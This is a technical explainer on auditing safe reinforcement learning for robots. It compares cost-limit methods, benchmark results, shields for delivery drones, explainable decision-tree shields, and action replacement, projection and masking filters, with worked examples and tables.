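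Specifying how often a behaviour should occur worked well for one behaviour at a time. When Roy and colleagues imposed five such constraints at once, the agent met them all but failed to reach the goal, because it settled into a trivial behaviour that it couldn't leave without breaking a constraint. They solved this by requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes and using that requirement's multiplier to strengthen the main reward as well. When they imposed an impossible requirement, that the agent never touch the ground, the requirement's multiplier grew without limit until learning collapsed, so they rescaled the multipliers to keep them bounded.

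The comparison favours stated rates, but it isn't quite fair, because the agents in the weight search trained for 3 million steps each and those with five constraints trained for 10 million. The search also used a crude grid, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would reduce the work. Even so, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, while stating another rate adds one number to the configuration.

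An auditor should still ask where that number came from. Roy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers ran an unconstrained agent to see what costs were typical, then set the limits accordingly. A limit chosen this way is suitable for testing an algorithm, but it isn't based on how much harm is acceptable.

### How often current methods meet their limits

Recent methods mostly try to stop the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The one from Hazra and colleagues, called IP3O, starts to act before the robot breaks the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the method adds a multiple of this term to the quantity that training minimises:

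x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, the term is an ordinary penalty on the excess. Below it, the term is negative, so it acts as a small reward for staying safe, which levels off at α. If α is 1, a policy earns 0.63 for being 1 below the limit and 0.95 for being 3 below, so extreme caution gains little. Hazra and colleagues prove that the method solves the original constrained problem if the term's weight is at least as large as the best multiplier, but designers rarely know that multiplier. Hazra and colleagues also report that the method balances reward and safety better than eight earlier methods. Neither of the two 2026 comparisons described below includes IP3O, so they don't independently test that result.

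CSPO, the method from Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the multiplier and adds a temporary push whenever the policy's cost exceeds the limit. The push is proportional to the excess divided by the square of the cost's slope. The slope measures how strongly small changes to the network affect the cost. For the same excess, the push is 100 times weaker at a slope of 10 than at a slope of 1, because a strong push on a steep slope would overshoot.

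Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. CSPO's cost was below the limit on all nine. PPO-Lag, a plain multiplier method, exceeded it on four, mostly by a small amount, with costs of 25.5, 25.8, 26.8 and 30.5. Another method, IPO, exceeded it on eight. The researchers designed CSPO themselves and set its strength separately for walking and navigation tasks. The reported costs are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable but discards the worst quarter of results, which a safety auditor most wants to see.

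Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*, a benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per environment, tested the final policies over 128 episodes, and counted a method as safe in an environment if its average cost was below 25.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe environments, of 24 | Highest reward among safe methods, of 24 |
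| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Uses a more responsive multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update | 20 | 6 |
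| PPOLag | Uses a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |

The fixed penalty, PPOCost, was safe in 12 environments and the plain multiplier in 23. The gap widened as the environments got harder. At the easiest level, both were safe in seven of eight environments, but at the hardest, the penalty was safe in two and the multiplier in all eight. Tuning a coefficient for each environment would probably have improved the penalty's results, but it would have required many more training runs.

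However, a stated limit did not guarantee safety. PPOSauté also has a limit, but it was safe half as often as the fixed-penalty method, so an auditor can't infer compliance from a method's name. PPOLag was safer but rarely earned the highest reward, which gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to choose a less reliable method.

PPOLag did much better here than in the CSPO tests. The tasks and settings differ, but the gap may be partly because a multiplier method pushes the average toward the limit itself, so small errors can put it on either side. Developers who need an average below 25 could train with a limit of 20.

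The figures above also come from robots that receive exact measurements of their position and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the robots camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy in five of the eight tasks. In the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. A warehouse robot that relies on cameras would be closer to this harder case.

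Results also vary from one training run to the next. On the easiest tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was about ±40% of that average with three runs and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was misleadingly narrow because the first runs happened to score similarly. Benchmarks like CRAX measure how well a method works on average, so an auditor still has to test the particular trained network that a customer buys.

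### What an average can hide

Suppose an auditor runs a robot for 100 episodes. In 99 of them the cost is 0, and in the remaining one it is 1,000. The average is

(99 × 0 + 1 × 1,000) / 100 = 10

so the robot passes a limit of 25 with plenty to spare. If each contact costs 1, the robot hit people 1,000 times in that episode. The result is a correct application of the limit, so the auditor can't object to the arithmetic. They should ask for the full list of episode costs, and for a second requirement such as a maximum for any single episode.

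The test can also miss a rare disaster. If one occurs in 1% of episodes, a test of 128 episodes, the number used in CRAX, misses it about 28% of the time. Suppose disasters costing 1,000 occur in 3% of episodes, so the true average cost is 30, which is over the limit. The robot still passes if the test includes no more than three disasters, because three give an average of 3,000/128, or about 23.4, which is under the limit. By the binomial formula, this happens about 46% of the time.

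### How many clean episodes are enough

Some claims concern the rate of episodes with any violation at all. If violations are independent and each episode has probability p of containing one, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean episodes that a robot with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass at most 5% of the time:

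0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

This formula gives the figure of about 3,000 clean trips in the warehouse example. With 128 clean episodes, an auditor can claim only that the violation rate is below about 2.3%. If one violation occurs during the test, the auditor needs about 4,740 episodes in total to make the original claim.

In simulation, CRAX runs about a million steps a second on its simpler tasks, so the test's 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would take a few seconds. On a physical robot with one-minute episodes, the same test would take 50 hours.

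Independent trials are harder to get. Suppose the auditor runs 100 episodes in each of 30 warehouse layouts, and the layout alone decides whether the robot hits someone. The 3,000 episodes then contain only 30 independent trials. If the robot hits no one in any of them, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it would hit someone in fewer than about 9.5% of layouts. Safety Gym avoids this problem by changing the layout every episode, but a real test site is usually one building. The auditor must also restart the count whenever the developer retrains the network.

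The robot carries only the network, so it produces no record of compliance unless someone installs sensors that measure the cost. Guarantees during operation require a component such as a shield. If someone relaxes the limit, the training configuration shows it, but an auditor could easily overlook a change in the cost function. For example, if the function is changed to count a near miss only within half a metre instead of one metre, the same limit of 25 permits more near misses.

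A policy trained with a fixed penalty needs the same tests over the same number of episodes, but has no stated limit to compare the results with. CRAX could classify PPOCost as passing in 12 environments and failing in 12 only because the benchmark supplied a limit of 25, which PPOCost never used in training. If an auditor measures an average cost of 31 for a robot trained this way, the developer still has to decide whether 31 is acceptable, and will do so after seeing the result.

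## A delivery drone behind a shield, and whether people can read the shield

Unlike a cost limit, a shield can still block unsafe actions after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the method using the example of a delivery drone that has to bring a package to its target without hitting a building or another drone.

The construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), who adapted it from earlier work on systems that respond continuously to inputs. They proved that their shield prevents every violation of the safety specification and blocks only actions that could lead to a violation according to the model. Both proofs assume that the real environment does only what the model allows.

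### From a specification to a game

Engineers start with a safety specification and a model of the environment. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the drone never enters a building" or "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes". The model divides the airspace into cells and lists where each move from each cell can end. It can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, which keeps the computation manageable. Current methods can handle billions of states.

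The engineers then treat the model as a game. The drone chooses a move, the environment responds with one of the outcomes that the model lists, and the drone loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. Treating the wind as an opponent covers the worst case, so a drone that can't lose this game is safe whichever of those outcomes the wind produces.

Readers can solve a smaller version of the article's grid by hand. Columns 1 to 5 run from west to east, and rows A to D run from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and row D is clear. On this stretch the drone can fly only north or east. With either move, a southwest wind may push it one cell to the northeast instead.

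The computation works backwards from the building:

1. Mark 5A, 5B and 5C as unsafe.
2. Mark a cell as dangerous if every move from it can end in a marked cell. From 4A, flying north can end in 5B, and flying east ends in 5A or 5B. From 4B, flying north can end in 5C, and flying east ends in 5B or 5C. Both cells are dangerous. 4C is not, because flying north from there ends in 4D or 5D.
3. Repeat with the enlarged set. From 3A, flying north can end in 4B, and flying east ends in 4A or 4B, so 3A is dangerous too.
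4. Stop when a round adds nothing. From 2A, flying north ends in 2B or 3B, and neither is marked.

The shield then allows every move that can't end in a marked cell.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | North or east | North or east | North or east | North only | Building |
| B | North or east | North or east | North only | Dangerous | Building |
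| A | North or east | North only | Dangerous | Dangerous | Building |

At 2A the shield already blocks flying east, although the building is three columns away. That move could put the drone in 3A, where two gusts could carry it into the wall whatever it did. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow the move. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, so it takes little time on a small model.

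Specifications can also include timing. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The shield won't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres, and 99 is the highest safe level in the model. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

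The computation produced the numbers 93 and 4, which are not in the specification, and an auditor can check both with a little arithmetic. The specification takes four lines, but the game built from it has 602 states, so even for a water tank the computed shield is much longer than the rule it enforces.

### Listing safe moves or correcting the chosen one

At 3B, a pre-shield lists only "north", and a post-shield changes "east" to "north". The drone flies north in both cases, but an auditor gets different evidence.

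A post-shield can log the move the policy proposed next to the one the drone executed. If the log contains hundreds of corrections near the same wall, the policy is relying on the shield to avoid it. Behind a pre-shield, the policy never proposes a blocked move, so the log contains only the list of allowed moves and the one the policy chose, and a reckless policy looks the same as a careful one. Engineers can fix this by also recording which move the policy would have ranked highest without the list.

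A post-shield also works with a policy that has already finished training, so a buyer could add one to a drone without retraining it. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranking of moves, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A pre-shield is easy to install when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do. (The choice between them also affects how well the agent learns.)

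A post-shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to train a policy after the shield corrects its move. One penalizes the policy for the unsafe proposal, which discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The other gives the unsafe proposal the reward earned by the safe replacement, so the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe moves. An auditor who tests the network without its shield is therefore testing a different system from the shielded drone. If an operator switches the shield off, the drone may fly into buildings because it never learned to avoid them.

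### A hostile drone and a windy city

In the first demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the learning agent delivers packages in a grid that also contains a second drone. The model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee covers every move the model allows that drone to make. The agent receives a reward at the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step.

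On average over five training runs, the agent with a pre-shield learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never collided, even during training. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too and earned about the same reward, so the shield's advantage after training was its guarantee against collisions. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a larger difference with a simulated car, which never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one.

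The second demonstration replaces the hostile drone with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the delivery drone at each step. Treating the wind as an opponent would rule out many useful routes, so the article uses a probabilistic shield. The shield blocks a move if the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps, counting the move itself, would be above a threshold ε even if the drone flew as safely as possible afterwards.

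The small grid shows how the calculation works. With a 5% chance of a gust at each step, the lowest achievable crash probabilities from the three dangerous cells are:

4B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%

4A: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 1 = 9.75%

3A: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%

In each line, the drone flies north. The first term covers a normal move and the second a gust. From 4B, for instance, a normal move reaches 4C, which is safe, and a gust ends in the building. The same kind of sum gives the risk of each eastward move, and the article's three thresholds then treat these moves differently:

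| Move | Lowest achievable risk | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East from 2A | 0.24% | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| East from 3B | 4.75% | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| East from 3A | 9.5% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the article's larger grid, the unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε at 0, it went all the way round the buildings, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training, as expected. More surprisingly, the two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than either no shield or a ban on all risk. These results come from one map with one wind pattern, so they don't show that 3% or 5% is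 a good threshold elsewhere.

Auditors should also check the 20-step horizon. Over unlimited time, even a tiny risk at each step makes a crash nearly certain, so designers usually look ahead only as far as the mission or the battery lasts. If the drone's real flights last 200 steps, a shield with a horizon of 20 doesn't calculate the risk of a whole flight.

### How permitted risks add up

Even with the right horizon, the threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole flight, as the survey example with two repeated actions showed. Suppose the drone flies along a wall for 20 steps while the wind blows towards it. Each step carries a 5% risk of a crash, but the drone could turn away at any moment without risk.

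With ε at 0.05 the shield allows every step. If the drone never turns away, the probability of a crash is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

That is almost 13 times the 5% in the configuration.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) look for a shield that keeps the probability of a crash over a whole run within a stated limit, whatever policy it is attached to. Ideally, the shield would also leave unchanged every policy that already meets the limit. They prove that no shield can do both in general.

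Their argument carries over to the drone. Suppose a gust at take-off carries the drone into an east or a west street with equal probability. Each street has a safe route and a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash, and the limit on crash risk for the whole flight is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the east street has a risk of 0.5 × 10% = 5%, so it complies, as does a policy that takes it only in the west street. A policy that takes the shortcut in both streets has a risk of 10% and doesn't comply.

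When a drone in the east street heads for the shortcut, the shield can't observe what the same policy would have done in the west street. Allowing the shortcut in both streets lets the 10% policy through, while blocking it in either street interferes with a policy that complies.

Any shield must therefore assume something about the flights that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the drone would have flown as safely as possible everywhere else. It allows both shortcuts and never interferes with a compliant policy, but it can let the drone exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both shortcuts. It keeps the drone within the limit, but in their tests it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

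They also define saturated shields, which stay within the limit but would exceed it if they allowed any additional policy. In the example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only in the east street and another only in the west street. Neither is better on safety grounds, so someone has to choose between them.

A log of past flights can be used to choose which actions the shield allows. The method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through the log one decision at a time. It adds a decision if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the risk limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because an early decision can use up risk that a more useful later one needs. The shield can also grow while the drone is in service, with an update after each flight. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it mid-flight could break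 the safety guarantee, even if each version of the shield is safe on its own.

They tested these shields on a drone delivery task with obstacles and a zone where other drones fly. Without a shield, an agent that only maximized reward crashed on 24% of its flights. Each entry below gives the crash probability with a shield, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Limit | Safest actions only | Earlier probabilistic shield | Shield built from a log | Shield that grows in service |
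| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0%; 20.7% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 1.0%; 21.8% | 0.9%; 21.4% |
| 5% | 0%; 20.7% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 5.0%; 25.9% | 4.9%; 25.4% |
| 20% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% | 16.0%; 53.8% |

At the 20% limit, the earlier kind of probabilistic shield blocked nothing, and the drone crashed as often as it did without one. When the agent moved at random under a 1% limit, the same kind of shield let the crash probability reach 5.2%. The new shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than the strict one. They use more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in the drone task, but the slowest handled about 700 decisions a second. They also require complete knowledge of the model, which is available for a grid world but not for a city.

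*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead makes the remaining risk part of the drone's state. The drone takes off with a risk allowance of 5%. Before the gust, the policy has to give each of the two possible outcomes its own allowance, and these must average no more than 5%. It could assign 10% to the east street and 0% to the west street, so that the drone may take the shortcut only if the gust carries it east.

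This avoids the problem of unobserved flights, because the policy commits before anyone knows which street the drone will enter. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training if the safety-relevant part of the model is known. The best policy under the limit also remains available, up to a small error in the calculated risks. The limit an auditor reads in the configuration now applies to the flight, and the drone can log its remaining risk allowance at every step.

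### Can an auditor read the shield?

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield as typically a large lookup table that lists the allowed actions for each state without giving reasons. The paper's largest example, for a car that can change speed on a three-lane highway, has 232,216 entries. An auditor reading one entry per second would need more than 64 hours to finish.

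They replace the table with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state that a person can follow from the top to an answer. The explanation has three levels. In their example, a car is at position 3 with an object at position 7, and the operator asks why the shield won't let the car keep its speed.

The first level explains how risky the state is. It sorts states into safe (every action is within the risk threshold), critical (only some actions are), dangerous (no action is, but no violation has occurred yet) and unsafe (a violation has occurred). The car's state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.

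The second level explains the risk of each action. Here only braking is safe, because the object is less than 5 metres away. At a greater distance the car could have kept its speed.

The third level shows the consequences of a blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there it hits the object within two steps even if it brakes. When outcomes are random, this level lists accidents that could follow the blocked action, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It starts with the most probable and stops when their combined probability passes the threshold. For a robot on a slippery grid with holes, the threshold was 7.5%, and the probabilities of the accidents listed for one blocked step added up to 8%.

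Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the size of the trees. The sizes below are in nodes, and each question or answer is one node.

| Task | Entries in the lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Average second-level tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
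| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest task: just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.)

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree. Splitting it into levels helps someone who asks about one situation, because they need only one path through the first-level tree and one second-level tree. It helps less if an auditor wants to read the whole shield. In the largest task, the first-level tree and eleven second-level trees of average size would together be about as long as the single tree of 555 nodes. Some second-level trees are also much longer than average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one has 81 nodes and the others are small.

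The trees have a clear advantage over readable summaries of a trained policy. Liu's rule sets overlapped substantially even between networks that agreed on only about half of their actions. But Rieder and colleagues' first-level tree puts every state of the model in the right category, so an auditor who has read it knows where the shield will intervene.

A tree's size depends on the quantities its questions can use, and people have to supply the useful ones, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues report that one more such quantity would shrink the three-lane tree drastically, but that defining it takes detailed knowledge of driving. The auditor also has to check how these quantities are defined. In the highway trees, the car can count as "next to" a vehicle that is more than 20 metres ahead, which most readers wouldn't assume.

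The study had no human participants, and Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes is almost certainly easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries, but nobody has tested whether an inspector would notice a wrong number in the tree. Muslimani and colleagues ran a similar test on reward functions, and experienced practitioners did much worse than one might hope.

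The trees also don't fit every shield, because they test only the current state. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from a log may allow a move after one flight history and block it after another. They also tested a version that ignores history, which would be easier to turn into a tree. In the drone task with a limit of 20%, that version allowed 23.9% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, compared with 65.6% for the version with memory. For now, a developer who wants a readable shield and a limit that covers the whole flight may have to accept a shield that blocks many more actions.

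### What an audit of a shield has to cover

The specification is the easiest part to read because it is short, and a probabilistic shield's safety level is a number. The auditor should check what the specification leaves out. For example, "never enter a building" doesn't mention people or power lines. The auditor should also check whether the safety level applies to each decision or to a whole flight, and how many steps ahead the calculation covers.

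The model needs more work, because every guarantee applies only to the model. On the three-lane highway, Rieder and colleagues set the permitted risk to zero, and the car still crashed a few times during training because the model was slightly inaccurate. An explanation based on the same model won't reveal such errors. If the model omits a crane, the decision tree will classify the crane's cell as safe and give a reason.

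Someone can also relax the shield by changing the model, without touching the threshold. In the small grid, a shield with ε at 0.03 blocks flying east from 3B because the risk is 4.75%. If someone changes the chance of a gust in the model from 5% to 3%, the calculated risk falls to 2.91% and the shield allows the move, although the real wind hasn't changed. An auditor who compares only thresholds between versions would miss this, so the developer also has to keep old versions of the model and the measurements used to set its probabilities.

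Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has to work only in environments that match the model, so the game counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, every action counts as safe and the shield blocks nothing. For example, if the water tank springs a leak and drains faster than the model allows, the shield stops protecting it. Such an event also proves that the model is wrong, so engineers can program the system to respond by raising an alarm and switching to a fallback, and an auditor should check that they have done so.

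The shield depends on accurate sensors because it looks up the state they report. If the drone is in 3B but its position sensor reports 2B, the shield allows it to fly east. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, an agent played a submarine game from images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. The submarine never broke the safety rules, but a real vehicle has no simulator to read from. Researchers have built shields for states that the sensors reveal only in part, but these shields have to be more cautious and are harder to compute.

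The computation can introduce errors. The usual method of calculating crash probabilities starts with zero for every state except the unsafe ones and updates the numbers in rounds, so it can underestimate the risk if it stops early. After one round on the small grid, 4A has a calculated risk of 5% instead of the true 9.75%, because 4B still counts as free of risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that produce upper bounds, and an auditor should ask which kind of bound the developer used.

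Finally, the shield needs a fallback for states in which no action is within the threshold. A gust or an error in the model can put the drone in such a state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions two options, which are a fixed response, such as braking or landing, and allowing only the safest action. Either can exceed the threshold. At 4A the safest action is to fly north, with a risk of 9.75%, which the shield would not allow elsewhere. Landing may be worse over a busy road. The auditor should test the fallback separately and find out how often the drone uses it.

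All of this is easier to check if the log records the reported state, the proposed and executed actions, the calculated risk, any use of the fallback and the version of the shield. The version is especially important for a shield that grows in service. If two drones leave the factory with the same shield, their shields may allow different moves a month later, so an auditor who examined one drone can't assume the findings apply to the other.

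## A pendulum and a quadrotor with unsafe actions replaced, projected or masked

The delivery drone chose among a few moves on a grid, so engineers could work out in advance which moves were safe in each cell. Many robots instead choose a value, such as a motor torque, from a continuous range. A safety filter for such a robot has to check actions while the robot moves, and it needs a rule for handling unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues tested the three common rules on two simulated balancing tasks.

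### One unsafe action, three results

Suppose a policy sets a motor torque on a scale from −1 to 1. In the current state, the verified safe torques run from −0.5 to 0.4, and the policy outputs 0.9.

Replacement discards the unsafe action and executes another one:

executed action = a if a ∈ A_safe(s), and ψ(s) otherwise

Here a is the action the policy proposes and A_safe(s) is the set of verified actions, as in the warehouse example. ψ(s) is a safe action that doesn't have to resemble the proposed action. It can be chosen at random from the safe set or by a fallback controller, which might substitute −0.2.

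Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

executed action = the â in A_safe(s) that minimises |a − â|

The result is 0.4, the upper end of the safe interval.

Masking stops the policy from choosing an unsafe action in the first place. If the robot has a short list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the rest:

π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions)

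If the policy gives braking a probability of 10%, holding speed 30% and accelerating 60%, and accelerating is unsafe, masking raises braking to 25% and holding speed to 75%.

Krasowski and colleagues found no existing way to mask a continuous range, so they proposed a linear rescaling that squeezes the whole range into the safe interval:

executed action = (a − a_min) × (safe_max − safe_min) / (a_max − a_min) + safe_min

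In the example, this gives 1.9 × 0.9 / 2 − 0.5 = 0.355. (Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre. It would use only the part of the safe interval from −0.4 to 0.4, and execute 0.36.)

Rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe. For instance, a proposal of 0.2 becomes 0.04. Replacement and projection would both leave it alone.

### The balancing benchmark

In one task, a motor must balance a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point while random disturbances push it.

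For each task, Krasowski and colleagues first computed a set of states from which the system can always stay safe, as long as the disturbance stays within stated bounds. The filter approves an action if every state it could lead to is in that set. Suppose the set ends at position 1 and a disturbance can shift the system by up to 0.1. An action predicted to move the system to 0.85 passes, because the system can get no further than 0.95, but an action predicted to move it to 0.95 fails, because the system could reach 1.05.

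They trained each of five common learning algorithms ten times with each filter. The algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN, and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. The baselines were the same algorithms without a filter.

No filtered system left the safe set during training or in the 30 test episodes afterwards. On the pendulum, nearly all the trained policies earned about the same reward and hardly needed the filter. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor. In the table below, replacement means substituting a random safe action, and an intervention is a step on which the filter changed the action. All rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

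| Algorithm | No filter: reward; violation rate | Replacement: reward; intervention rate | Projection: reward; intervention rate | Masking: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, continuous | −0.86; 94% | −0.39; 23% | −0.31; 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11; 0% | −0.13; 2% | −0.34; 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90; 95% | −0.19; 12% | −0.25; 26% | −0.16 |

Without a filter, SAC had a violation rate of 96%. With replacement, its reward was −0.15 and 5% of steps needed intervention, compared with −0.20 and 52% with projection. DQN's reward was −0.05 with replacement, −0.09 with projection and −0.15 with masking.

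Replacement did best on average, though projection beat it with continuous PPO and masking beat it with TD3. Replacement was also the easiest to implement for continuous actions. The evidence comes from two small simulated tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues ask for harder benchmarks before anyone draws firm conclusions about which method is best.

They suggest that projection did worse because it puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions may remain. Small numerical errors can then make the projection problem unsolvable, so the system needs a fallback controller anyway.

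Discrete PPO is the exception in the table. It had no violations in the test even without a filter, and it earned a slightly better reward than any filtered version in its row. By the formula used for the previous robots, 30 episodes without a violation support only the claim that fewer than about 9.5% of episodes contain one. An auditor still couldn't assume that every unfiltered policy is dangerous, or that testing a filtered policy without finding violations gives any evidence of how it would behave without the filter.

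### A penalty for triggering the filter

When the filter changes an action, the designer must decide what the policy learns from that step. As with the drone's shield, training can penalise the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the executed action earned. Krasowski and colleagues tested both options and two more: crediting the executed action instead of the proposed one, and learning from both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

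Averaged over the algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection, and the reward exceeded the average of the unfiltered baselines. A constant penalty was enough to achieve this. Results for individual algorithms varied more. With a fallback controller, the penalty cut discrete PPO's intervention rate from 41% to 1% and improved its reward from −0.34 to −0.19. For continuous PPO, it cut the rate from 27% to 8%, but the reward fell from −0.27 to −0.31.

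Crediting the executed action had a very different effect on PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its recent policy. With random replacement, the continuous version ended up needing the filter on 86% of steps and the discrete version on 82%. Neither had any violations, so an audit that counted only violations would have missed how much both policies relied on the filter.

This penalty modifies the reward, but it has a more limited role than the collision penalties in the driving rewards. Judging from how the filter works, a badly chosen coefficient makes the robot worse at its task but not less safe, as long as the filter stays on.

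### When different proposals have the same result

With projection, proposals of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 all lead to a torque of 0.4. The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so the policy gets no signal that 0.5 was nearly safe and 1.0 was not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. A fixed fallback action should make it worse, because proposals of −0.9 and 0.9 would both lead to a torque of −0.2. Linear rescaling should avoid it, because different proposals always give different torques.

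Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put a projection filter during training. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the policy proposes an action and learns from the outcome without any information about the projection. It can also be the last layer of the policy network, in which case training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action.

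An optimal policy provably earns the same expected return in either arrangement. For algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only how good each state is, the training updates are also identical.

The arrangements do differ for algorithms such as TD3, which learn a single best action for each state. These use a critic that estimates how much return each action will bring, and move the policy in the direction in which the estimate rises. Suppose the best torque is 0.1 but the policy proposes 0.9, so the robot executes 0.4. With the filter in the policy, the update multiplies two slopes:

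(change in return per change in executed torque) × (change in executed torque per change in proposal)

The first slope points towards a lower torque. The second is zero, because a slightly lower proposal such as 0.89 still leads to 0.4. Their product is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change. When an action has several dimensions, the gradient loses only the component perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, so training can still move the policy along the edge.

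A perfect critic has the same problem when the filter is in the environment, because it has learned that all torques above 0.4 earn the same return, so its estimate is flat there. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors can create enough slope to move the policy out of the flat region. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy, and their results with TD3 were consistent with this. On a quadrotor task, the average return was −49.4 with the filter in the environment and −66.3 with it in the policy. On a navigation task around obstacles, the figures were −34.2 and −51.3.

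A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the executed action can restore the missing information:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w at 1, a proposal of 0.9 loses 0.25 points and a proposal of 0.5 loses 0.01, so the policy can learn which is closer to safe. For a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict future penalties. With this or an older remedy, TD3 with the filter inside the policy matched or beat penalised TD3 with the filter in the environment on all four of their tasks, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

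They also report how the weight w affects interventions. For TD3 with the filter in the environment, the table gives the average number of interventions per episode, followed by the average return. In the energy task, the agent runs a battery and a heat pump in a building.

| Weight w | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 194; −49.4 | 84; −34.2 | 17.2; −16.1 |
| 0.1 | 170; −49.8 | 86; −34.2 | 3.1; −18.7 |
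| 0.5 | 64; −43.8 | 80; −32.7 | 0.4; −20.0 |
| 1 | 66; −43.3 | 94; −39.1 | 0; −23.1 |
| 2 | 46; −42.8 | 97; −48.1 | 0; −20.9 |

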